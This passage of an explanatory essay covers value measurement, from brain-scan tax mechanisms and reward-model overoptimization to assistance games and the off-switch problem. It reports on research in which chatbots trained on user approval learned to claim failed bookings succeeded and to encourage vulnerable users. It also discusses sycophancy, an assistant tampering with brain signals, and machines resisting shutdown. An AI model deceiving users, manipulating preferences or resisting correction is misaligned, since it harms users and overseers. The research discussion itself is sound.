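4. The group bought the good if the reported values added up to more than the cost, counting each high value as $9 and each low one as $1.
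5. If the group bought it, she received its value to her in cash and paid a tax. The tax depended on her report and on what a program had guessed from her brain activity in step 1.

| | Scan suggests a high value | Scan suggests a low value |
|---|---|---|
| She reports high | Pays $1 | Pays $16 |
| She reports low | Pays $30 | Receives $20 |

Afterwards the group shared any surplus or shortfall equally, so the budget always balanced.

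Suppose the program guesses correctly 60% of the time. Someone with a high value who reports it honestly pays 0.6 × $1 + 0.4 × $16 = $7 on average. If she lies, she pays 0.6 × $30 − 0.4 × $20 = $10 on average. Someone with a low value pays nothing on average if he is honest and $10 if he lies. In a group of five honest people, three of whom have high values, the taxes raise $21 on average, and each person pays another $0.80 to cover the rest of the $25. The people with high values then pay $7.80 on average for something worth $9 to them, and the others pay $0.80 for something worth $1.

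Krajbich and colleagues first scanned 14 people in a simpler voting task, without telling them that a program would try to predict their values. The program was right 60% of the time. They then gave 10 new people the full task for 50 rounds each and told them about the 60% figure. The program was right 56% of the time in these rounds, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Even so, participants reported high values honestly 99.5% of the time and low ones 96.5% of the time.

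Because the reports were so accurate, the groups nearly always made the right decision. They achieved 93% of the largest possible surplus (the total value of the goods they bought minus the cost). Nobody played under the best rule that used only reports and met the other three conditions, but its calculated surplus is 23% of the maximum. Under that rule, a group of 25 would buy the good less than 2% of the time when 20 people have high values, even though 13 are enough to make it worth buying.

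### Why a weak signal is enough

The groups based their decisions only on the participants' reports, which supplied the accurate information, and used the scans only to set the taxes. A program that is wrong 44% of the time would be a poor guide to what a group should buy, but for setting taxes it only had to make lying cost more on average than it saved.

A simplified version of the tax shows how weak the signal can be. Suppose a lie would save someone G dollars, and she pays an extra D dollars whenever the scan disagrees with her report. If the scan is right with probability p, honesty costs her D·(1 − p) on average and lying costs her D·p. Lying doesn't pay as long as

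D ≥ G / (2p − 1).

If a lie would save her $8, the penalty has to be at least:

| Accuracy of the scan | Smallest penalty that deters the lie |
|---|---|
| 100% | $8 |
| 80% | $13 |
| 60% | $40 |
| 56% | $67 |
| 51% | $400 |

The method works with any accuracy above 50%, but an inaccurate scan puts honest people at risk of a penalty. At 56% accuracy, an honest person pays the $67 penalty 44% of the time. The group shares the money back out, so she breaks even on average, but someone who particularly dislikes losses might refuse to take part.

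Krajbich (2011), a doctoral thesis, proves that the same idea works for far more than public goods. The proof treats a person's report as a forecast of what the scanner will show:

1. For each value a person might have, work out the probability of each possible scanner reading.
2. Grade her report with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score to someone who forecasts the true probabilities. One such score is the logarithm of the probability that her report gave to the reading that occurred.
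3. Multiply the scores until a false report loses more on average than anyone could gain by lying.
4. Turn the scores into taxes and share the proceeds equally.

This makes honest reporting the best strategy under any decision rule, as long as different values produce different probabilities. Voluntary participation needs a stronger condition, that no value's pattern of readings is a blend of the patterns from other values. With only two possible values, any informative signal meets this condition. The proof also assumes that the number of possible values is finite, that people care only about their average earnings and that they can't influence the signal.

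The thesis tested the incentives in two further experiments, with computer-generated signals instead of brain scans. In one, 50 people received a value of $1 in one round and $9 in another, with a signal that was right 80% of the time. They were honest about 98% of the $1 values and 88% of the $9 values. But when the good was worth $1 to them, 22% voted against using the scheme, although they could expect to gain from it.

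In the other experiment, 30 students each had one of 20 possible values and chose how much of a good to produce. When their contributions depended only on their reports, they understated their values by an average of 5.5. When an imprecise signal also affected their taxes, they understated them by 0.02, and group earnings rose from 88% to 99.95% of the maximum. Krajbich, Camerer and Rangel (2017) likewise report in *Exploring the scope of neurometrically informed mechanism design* that such schemes can handle many possible values and people who dislike risk and losses, as most of their participants did.

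The thesis suggests that pupil dilation, facial muscle activity, or predictions based on someone's past behaviour could replace the brain signal. An AI assistant's rough guess about its user could therefore play the same role. But the thesis warns that designers would have to collect behavioural data covertly, because the scheme fails if people can manipulate the signal. For example, someone who knew that her visits to a park would raise her taxes might stop going.

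### Assigned values and believed accuracy

The 2009 experiment shows that people can be induced to report a number they have just read on a screen. The researchers assigned the values and so knew the right answer in every round, and they trained the program for each round on the same person's other 49 rounds. A city deciding whether to build a park would have no such answers to train on. The program also picked its 100 voxels from anywhere in the brain, so it may have detected the sight of an 8 or a 9 instead of value. The taxes would work either way, but anyone using the scans to learn what people value could be misled.

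The incentives depended on what participants believed about the scanner. Krajbich and colleagues analysed the scans only afterwards and gave no feedback during the task, so a scanner that recorded nothing would have produced the same reports if people had trusted it equally. Participants guessed that the program would be right 64% of the time. Under the experiment's taxes, someone with a high value does better by lying if the accuracy is below about 55%. The measured accuracy was 56%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a true accuracy below that threshold. The researchers had also explained to participants, with worked calculations, that honesty would earn the most money, so some may have just followed that advice.

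The scheme probably also failed the voluntary participation condition, which requires about 60% accuracy. At 56% accuracy, in a group of five with three high values, someone with a low value would pay $1.64 on average for something worth $1 to them. This did not affect the results because participants could not opt out of a round.

Participants were free to try to control their brain activity. Making it noisier would have reduced their earnings, because honest participants earn more when the program is accurate. But someone who could make a high value look low at will could report "low" and collect $20 instead of paying about $7. Nobody knows whether people could learn to do this, and they would have much more reason to try if a real tax bill depended on it.

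Even a perfect version of the scheme would deter lies without correcting mistakes, because an accurate scan would match the report of a neighbour who wrongly expects to use the garden every day.

### Environmental policies and the value signal

In Caltech's 2009 announcement of the experiment, Antonio Rangel, who led it, imagined scanning a random sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway instead of holding a vote. This would be much harder than the experiment, because the scan would have to measure how much people valued the road. The subjective value signal might not track the value of public goods the way it tracks the value of snacks.

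Mel Khaw and colleagues tested this in 2015 in *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*. They scanned 30 people while they looked at six snacks, six consumer goods, six daily activities and six environmental proposals. Afterwards the participants valued each item outside the scanner, using a method that earlier researchers had used for that class:

| Class | How participants valued it | Did their answers have consequences? |
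|---|---|---|
| Snacks | Auction bids | Yes |
| Consumer goods | Choices between pairs | Yes |
| Daily activities | Ratings of pleasantness | No |
| Environmental proposals | Contingent valuation: yes or no to various increases in utility bills | No |

Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the ventral striatum or both rose with the value of the snacks, consumer goods and activities. It showed no significant relationship with what people said they would pay for the environmental proposals. Participants said they would pay more for the proposals than they bid for snacks, but the proposals produced less activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. All four classes produced similar activity in brain networks involved in attention, so participants had not simply ignored the proposals.

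People gave much the same answers when the researchers repeated the questions about the proposals, so they were not answering at random either. Fifteen people also valued the proposals by bidding on them and by choosing between them. Their stated payments correlated at 0.55 with their bids and 0.39 with their choices, so the methods agreed moderately well.

One explanation is that stated payments are a different kind of value from a bid for a snack. Someone might bid on a chocolate bar based on how much she wants it, but answer a question about her utility bill by working out what a responsible citizen should pay. Khaw and colleagues found weak evidence for this in 12 participants, whose stated payments correlated with activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region associated with cognitive control and with switching between ways of making decisions. They also took longer to answer.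 But the researchers had selected these participants because their brain activity correlated positively with their stated payments overall, so a positive correlation was likely to appear somewhere in their brains.

The hypothetical payments probably don't explain this result on their own. Earlier studies did find weaker value signals when nothing was at stake, but brain activity tracked the ratings of daily activities, which had no consequences either.

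Alternatively, people may really value the environment in ways that the usual signal doesn't capture. Ugazio and colleagues found that the value of saving lives correlated with activity outside the regions that tracked money. Or the signal may be present but too compressed to detect, because the brain was rescaling it among familiar things like snacks. Other studies have found that donations to charity produce activity in the usual value regions, so the signal captures at least some public benefits.

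The experiment may also have been too small to be conclusive. Average brain activity had a correlation of 0.88 with average bids across the six snacks, but only 0.34 with average stated payments across the six proposals. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval for the second correlation runs from roughly −0.65 to 0.90, which includes the result for snacks. Participants also saw each proposal for only two seconds at a time in the scanner, which may be too short to value a policy, even if it is long enough to value a snack.

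A larger experiment could separate these explanations by asking people for both real and hypothetical payments for snacks and environmental projects. If the original study was too small, the missing correlation should appear with more items, even when the payments are hypothetical. If people construct stated payments differently, brain activity should track real payments for the environment but not hypothetical ones. If the signal does not reflect environmental values, it should not track even the real payments.

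### Real donations

Nik Sawe and Brian Knutson have run part of that experiment. According to Stanford Bio-X, a research institute, they scanned 20 people who were deciding whether to donate money to protect state and national parks. The National Parks Conservation Association reports that each participant had $24 to give and considered more than 70 combinations of a park, a proposed use of its land and a requested donation. The proposed uses ranged from mining to a children's nature camp. They were hypothetical, but one of each person's decisions was binding, and any money they gave in that decision went to a real parks charity.

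Pictures of famous parks such as Yosemite activated the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, so the usual value regions respond to environmental goods. But the Stanford dissertation *The neuroeconomics of environmental decision-making* reports that donations depended more on how much people disliked the proposed use of the park than on how much they liked the park. People were more likely to donate when they had more activity in the anterior insula, a region associated with negative feelings, and less likely to donate when they had more in the medial prefrontal cortex.

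This is some evidence that real payments and more items would not be enough to make environmental values look like snack values. A decoder that treated activity in the medial prefrontal cortex as value would tend to give its lowest scores to the parks that people paid to protect. However, unlike someone buying a snack, someone who donates to stop a mine is trying to prevent something bad, so her donation reflects her view of the mine as well as the park. A system that learned what Yosemite was worth from donations against mining would probably overestimate what people would pay to keep out a nature camp.

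Researchers have also combined brain data with choices to predict what larger groups will do. In the 2017 study *When Brain Beats Behavior*, people in a scanner decided whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex was higher when they looked at projects they went on to fund. The study used these measurements to forecast the projects' success with the public, and according to its title, brain activity did better than the participants' own choices. If so, scans can add information about demand that a small survey would miss. But predicting how much a project raises does not show whether its backers will be glad they paid.

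## What happens when a system optimises the measure?

A researcher who tests a measure of value usually applies it to a set of options and checks how well the results match what people bid, choose or say. An assistant would search through thousands of options and act on the one that scores highest. The measure is more likely to overrate that option than most others, so it can be accurate in a study and still fail when an assistant optimises it.

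### Choosing the highest score

Suppose Anna's assistant is looking for a flat for her. It gives each flat a score, which is what the flat is worth to her plus an error. Worth and error vary independently between flats, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A flat can get a high score because Anna would like it or because the assistant has overrated it. So although the errors average zero across all the flats, with these numbers error makes up half of the highest score on average.

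| Flats searched | Average error in the winner's score | What the winner is worth | What it is worth if 1 listing in 1,000 is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer’s curse*, show that we should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate even when the estimates are unbiased. Anna still gains from a longer search if this is the only problem. The assistant could also correct its predictions by multiplying each score by

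variance of worth / (variance of worth + variance of error),

which is one half here. If it knew some flats less well than others, the correction would also improve its choices, because it would mark those flats down more.

The last column adds a typing mistake in one listing in 1,000, which gives the flat a perfect score whatever its quality. A researcher who tested the assistant on 100 random flats would have a 90% chance of seeing no faulty listings. But a search through 1,000 flats will include at least one 63% of the time, and the assistant will then choose a flat that is no better than average. Beyond a certain point, a longer search makes Anna worse off.

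The title of *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper's simulations compare several kinds of error. When the errors followed a bell curve, the true value of the selected option kept rising as the search grew to 65,536 options. It never rose much above zero when the errors followed a Lévy distribution, which produces enormous errors fairly often.

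### Over-optimised reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in RLHF. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people:

1. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better.
2. They trained smaller reward models on these labels.
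3. They optimised a language model's answers for a smaller model's score, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the best.
4. They checked the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When they kept the best of n answers, the gain in the gold score followed

gain = d·(α − β·d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and by twice that distance it has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after searching through up to 1,000 answers, and it also held when they searched through 60,000.

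Ordinary noise can explain why the gold score rose more slowly than the smaller model's score, but not why it fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. A penalty on KL divergence did no better than stopping the training early.

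These models were small by current standards, but later experiments have found the same problem elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that train on picks without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove it.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias examined how much additional data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain they could reach grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

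Their theory suggests why. With 1,000 comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among 44 answers, and with a million, every pair among 1,414. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 44 answers is on average about 2.2 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 1,414 about 3.3. A thousand times as much data therefore increases the gain by only about half. The experiments do not settle the exact formula, since the plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. The practical advice is to let a model move further from its original behaviour only as the logarithm of the developer's data grows.

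A limit on KL divergence does not always prevent very large errors. A language model could raise its average reward by very occasionally producing an answer that the reward model hugely overrates, which would barely change its overall behaviour. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that keeping the best of n answers avoids the severe form of this failure for a broad class of rewards with large extremes that excludes the Lévy distribution.

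In the experiments by Gao, Aouad and their colleagues, the gold model's score is correct by definition. Real raters can be wrong about which answer is better, and a system can learn to exploit their mistakes too.

### Flattery and manipulation

A system can get a higher rating for an answer without improving it, for instance by flattering the user or hiding a mistake. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on users' approval teaches a chatbot to do this. They used language models to play the users and repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up.

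In one scenario, simulated users asked a chatbot for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when they were told about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It also learned to discourage users from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

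In another scenario, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by things like drugs or theft. Some were vulnerable, meaning that they approved when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them from what it knew about them and to encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests for sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing to please them) and toxicity.

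Two obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

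The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how common such users are, only that a chatbot can learn to target them even when they are uncommon. Paid raters should be harder to exploit individually, because a chatbot usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. But Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study with real people by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained with RLHF learned to convince raters that wrong answers were right.

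Something similar happened outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the chatbot had become too flattering. OpenAI said the update could also validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update had done well in tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy.

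Flattery can persist because people like it. Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, sycophantic answers made people more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. The participants still rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who trained on these ratings would reinforce the flattery. The 50% figure may not hold for current models.

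### Tampering with a brain signal

Suppose Anna wears a headband, and her assistant earns reward when a decoder estimates that she values what is happening. The assistant could raise the reading by making her life better, but it would have other options:

- It could change the sensor, by moving the headband or sending false data to the decoder.
- It could change what the signal responds to. The value signal seems to depend on what Anna compares an option with, so the assistant could show her three terrible flats before a mediocre one. Activity in the ventral striatum also rises when something grabs attention, so startling her might work too.
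- It could change her brain, with drugs or electrical stimulation. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever again and again to stimulate certain parts of their own brains.

Showing Anna bad flats first is the most likely problem in the near future, because it needs no special access and estate agents already do it. A better decoder would not help, since her brain might really be producing a stronger signal.

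A more accurate measure of pleasure might not solve the problem either. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that stimulates a person's brain to give her whatever experiences she would enjoy. She could not tell them from real life. A meter of experienced utility would read very high, but Nozick thought people would have good reasons not to use the machine. They want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them, and they want to be a certain kind of person.

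Experiments give Nozick only partial support. Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to leave, compared with 13% of those told they were really prisoners and half of those told they were really rich artists in Monaco. This suggests that people are reluctant to enter the machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. In another study, by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29% of people said they would enter the machine, but 53% would take a pill with similar effects and 89% would take one that improved their abilities.

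Someone who thinks only pleasure matters can say that the people who refuse are making a mistake. Their view is a normative assumption, and no reading from the machine could show whether it is true. A system built to maximise the reading would act on that assumption for everyone, including those who would refuse.

### Influenceable preferences

An AI system's actions can change even a person's honest and considered wishes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first showing scores −100 by his original wishes, and each later showing scores 100 by his new ones. By the third showing, the system has a higher total than if it had left him alone.

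Carroll and colleagues prove that this is a general risk when a system adds up scores based on what the person wants at each moment. In a simplified setting with one possible change in what the person wants, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause that change if the long-run average score after it is higher than the system could achieve without it. Planning less far ahead removes some of these incentives but creates others. For example, a recommender that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait because it does not count the trust it later loses.

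We also can't tell from the numbers whether a change is bad. Bob might hate his first piano lessons and later love playing, with exactly the same scores as in the conspiracy theory example, but most people would object only to the conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose wishes should count:

| Whose wishes score the system? | Where the answer fails |
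|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | She may be held to wishes she would have outgrown |
| Those she would have had without the system | The system cannot help her improve on them, and may still influence her badly |
| Hers at each moment, but the system may not alter how her wishes would have developed | It may be able to do almost nothing |
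| Hers at the next moment only | It ignores later harm, as with clickbait |
| One set of wishes chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| All the wishes she could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | If they conflict, the system may have to do nothing |

They suggest that standard RLHF resembles the second answer, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. The last answer, their own proposal, would let a tutor teach something that a student would be glad to learn both before and after the lessons, but would not let anyone push Bob into piano lessons that he hates at first.

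### Hibbard's safeguard

Hibbard's design, which uses models of people as they are now to score each possible future, is close to the third answer. If the system considered putting Anna in an experience machine, her bliss inside it would not automatically count in favour of the plan. The design also averages scores only over people who exist now, so the system has no reason to create new people who are easy to please.

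This improves on rewarding smiles or brain signals, but a system can still influence people in order to satisfy their present wishes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, and who would hate it if he became one. An assistant judged by his present wishes should talk him into it and keep encouraging him, however miserable he became.

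Hibbard's system would regularly relearn people's values and could not reject an update, even one its current objective did not favour. However, if it plans beyond the next update, it has a reason to stop people's values from changing before then, so that the updated system keeps the same objective. Relearning also won't undo past influence. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, an updated system will learn that he wants conspiracy theories.

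The problem of the faulty flat listing also arises here, because each modelled person explores only a short stretch of the simulated future. A search through a vast number of futures would tend to find ones that look wonderful on a short visit but have problems elsewhere, or ones where the model of the person is wrong.

### Which corruption is easier to notice?

At present, reports are easier to corrupt than brain signals. A chatbot needs only words to flatter someone, and developers already use people's approval in training. Few people wear brain sensors, and portable decoders barely work on someone new. But if developers optimised for such a noisy signal, the system could exploit its many errors. Choices are as easy to corrupt as reports, since a website can change what people click on by changing what it shows them.

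Physical tampering is probably easier to notice than flattery. An engineer can inspect a headband, a blood test can detect a drug, and Anna may complain that she feels no better. Flattery leaves behind an ordinary conversation that the user liked. If it affects only 2% of users, it may not show up in average test scores, so developers would have to read conversations with the people most at risk. A change in how the options are presented to Anna would be just as hard to spot, even if the measure were a brain signal.

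Using both kinds of evidence would help catch some of these cases, because the two measures would disagree. If an assistant stimulated Anna's brain, her reading might rise while she said she was miserable. If it flattered her into a bad decision, she might rate the conversation highly but feel worse a month later. But if the assistant had changed what she wanted, her answers, choices and brain activity could all agree. A record of what she wanted before would reveal the change, but not whether it was for the worse.

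## Can a system learn values while it acts?

In the flat search and the reward-model experiments, a system maximised a fixed score that only estimated what people wanted. A system could instead stay unsure what Anna wants, learn from her as it works, and let her stop it. Its designers would not need a complete account of her values before switching it on.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game between a person and a machine, now usually called an assistance game:

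1. The person has a reward function, which scores whatever happens. She knows it and the machine does not.
2. The machine starts with a probability for each reward function she might have.
3. Both of them act, and each sees what the other does.
4. Both receive the same reward, the one her function gives.

The machine's payoff is how much its actions actually benefit the person, so it gains nothing by flattering her. It also does not adopt her desires as its own. A robot that watches her make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for her without wanting coffee itself.

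Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but in an assistance game she has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot might then conclude that she strongly prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she instead makes one of each, her own work is worth 0.04 less, but a robot that understands the hint will make 50 of each, worth 50, which is 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

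### The off-switch example

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal changes this.

Suppose Anna's assistant is clearing her attic and finds a box of old papers. Throwing it out is worth +10 to her if the papers are rubbish and −20 if they are letters she wants to keep. The assistant gives rubbish a probability of 0.6. It can act without asking, stop, or announce its plan and let Anna stop it:

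- Acting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Stopping: 0
- Deferring to Anna: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because Anna knows what the box is worth to her and will stop the assistant exactly when it should stop. The paper proves that if the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome from the action.

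The result depends on the link between Anna's decision and the value of the box. If a loose wire, rather than Anna, cut the power half the time, waiting to see whether it did would be worth −1, and the assistant would do better to stop.

People also make mistakes. If Anna gives the wrong answer one time in five, deferring is worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2,

which is still the best option. It stops being the best if she is wrong more than about 43% of the time, and the assistant should then leave the box alone without asking.

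Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors use a more forgiving model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the machine's estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the better alternative is

σ²·(average slope) − |μ|·(chance that she overrules the machine's best guess).

The slope is how quickly the probability that she lets the machine continue rises with the value of the action. The machine is therefore better off deferring when it is very uncertain and her decisions follow her interests closely. Neither condition holds for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and according to the paper, it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

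Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose. In the paper's simulations, this drawback grew with the number of actions the machine had to choose from.

### When the machine is wrongly certain

Now suppose the assistant is certain that the papers are rubbish. It expects 10 from acting and only 8 from deferring to Anna, who would wrongly save the box one time in five. So it throws the box out without asking, and if the papers were her letters, she loses 20. With these numbers, the assistant stops asking once it is more than 89% sure.

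*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error could make a machine falsely certain. In its example, the machine has a 10% chance of containing a sign error, and for half of the possible people, the error makes a very harmful action look excellent to the machine. In the resulting 5% of cases, the machine takes the action whatever the person says, and she loses 50. This is an average loss of 2.5, and she can gain at most 2 from any game, so she should expect to lose however well she plays.

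Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty machine calculates that she would be better off if it ignored her. If the designers program it to obey the command unconditionally, she can get an average of 0.9. But in a variant where the machine can avoid situations in which the command works, it avoids them, and she loses on average again. Carey's example does not contradict the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the machine's probabilities are right, but he objects that people need an off switch most when something in the machine is wrong.

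A machine can also become impossible to correct even when its program has no errors. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot who take turns building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are stacked, and it is the person's turn. To build shape A, she has to put the next block beside the stack. Shape B needs one block beside the stack and one on top, in either order.

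The robot assumes that she picks at random among the efficient moves. It therefore expects a block at the side from everyone who wants A and from half of those who want B. If it gave A a probability of b beforehand, a block at the side raises this to

2b / (1 + b).

If the robot starts out 30% sure that she wants shape A, it is still only 46% sure after she puts her block at the side, so it puts the last block on top and completes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot completes B by adding one at the side. She cannot get shape A if the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure that she wants B.

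Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes a person chooses her moves to inform it. Someone who wants B can make that clear by building upwards, so the robot now takes a block at the side to mean A. They prove that in a certain class of games this lets the robot identify the person's goal in one step. The risk is that someone who wants B but does not know that the robot is looking for hints starts at the side and gets A. They acknowledge that earlier researchers worried about this kind of sensitivity to wrong assumptions, but argue that the robot still gives people more control over the result.

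### Does deference fade?

A machine that keeps learning will become more certain and may lose its reason to defer. Suppose the attic holds many similar boxes, and Anna wants to keep either all of them or none. She lets the assistant throw out the first. She errs one time in five, so her approval is four times as likely if the papers are rubbish, and the assistant's probability that they are rubbish rises from 60% to 86%. A second approval raises it to 96%, and the assistant throws out the third box without asking. If she then protested about the fourth, the probability would fall only to 86%, and throwing the box out would still look worthwhile.

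Anna gains from this on average if the assistant's model of her is right. But she may have approved both boxes after glancing at the same misleading label. The second approval would then add no evidence, and the assistant would be far too confident.

Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Berkeley centre led by Stuart Russell, who co-authored both 2016 papers. Its example is an AI system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The system has a reason to learn more about colours but none to reconsider the paperclips.

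Defenders reply that once a machine has learned what people want, it no longer needs correction and would serve them worse if it kept deferring to their mistakes. This is a good reply if the machine learns correctly, but the critics want people to keep control in case it doesn't.

The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem also applies to assistance games, because they need a model of how a person's values produce her actions. In the attic, the model was that Anna answers correctly four times out of five. If the assistant had assumed that she answers wrongly four times out of five, it would have learned the opposite from the same replies, and asking more questions would not show which assumption was right.

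Russell and his colleagues accept part of the criticism in their papers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, and tell designers to represent its uncertainty accurately. They add that even a machine that knew someone's values perfectly might need an off switch, because the person may know facts that the machine doesn't. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what they want can always do better than one that follows orders literally. They also study how a robot could detect that its model of a person is wrong, and suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

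In one of their methods, the robot follows orders for a while and checks whether its model would have predicted them. If an assistant couldn't predict which boxes Anna keeps, that would be a warning that it has misunderstood her. Carey objects that a safeguard against some errors still leaves people unable to correct the machine when it makes others.

Good intentions and a sound model of the person may not be enough to make a machine accept shutdown. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that a machine with private information can resist shutdown even when it shares the person's goals. For example, an assistant that had found damp spreading from the box might take Anna's "leave it" as a sign that she hadn't seen the damp. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that guarantee proper shutdown in an assistance game. One is that the person never asks for shutdown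 when carrying on would be better, and another is that the machine knows everything the person has observed.

Some researchers therefore want to secure the off switch separately. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result covers only machines that already try to maximise a person's utility, and building such machines is an unsolved problem. It offers a method for modifying any goal so that a system pursuing the goal accepts changes to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of utilities that designers specify in advance. These approaches could keep people in control of a system that has misunderstood them, but they don't settle what the system should do while it is running.

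### From toy games to Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because the machine has to plan for everything it might learn later. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that made the calculation exponentially easier and did not require assuming that the person is rational. But researchers still could not solve games with realistic numbers of goals.

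Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible blueprints, while earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most early guesses were wrong and lost points. The new method trains a neural network to predict the blueprint and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to plan.

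The researchers tested it with simulated people on houses it had not seen in training:

| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | None |
| Trained to imitate an expert human helper | 241 | 3% |
| Trained in an assistance game | 179 | 26% |

Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. The assistant also learned from corrections. After it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The comparison with the imitator doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF, because the imitator had received only the first stage of the usual chatbot training.

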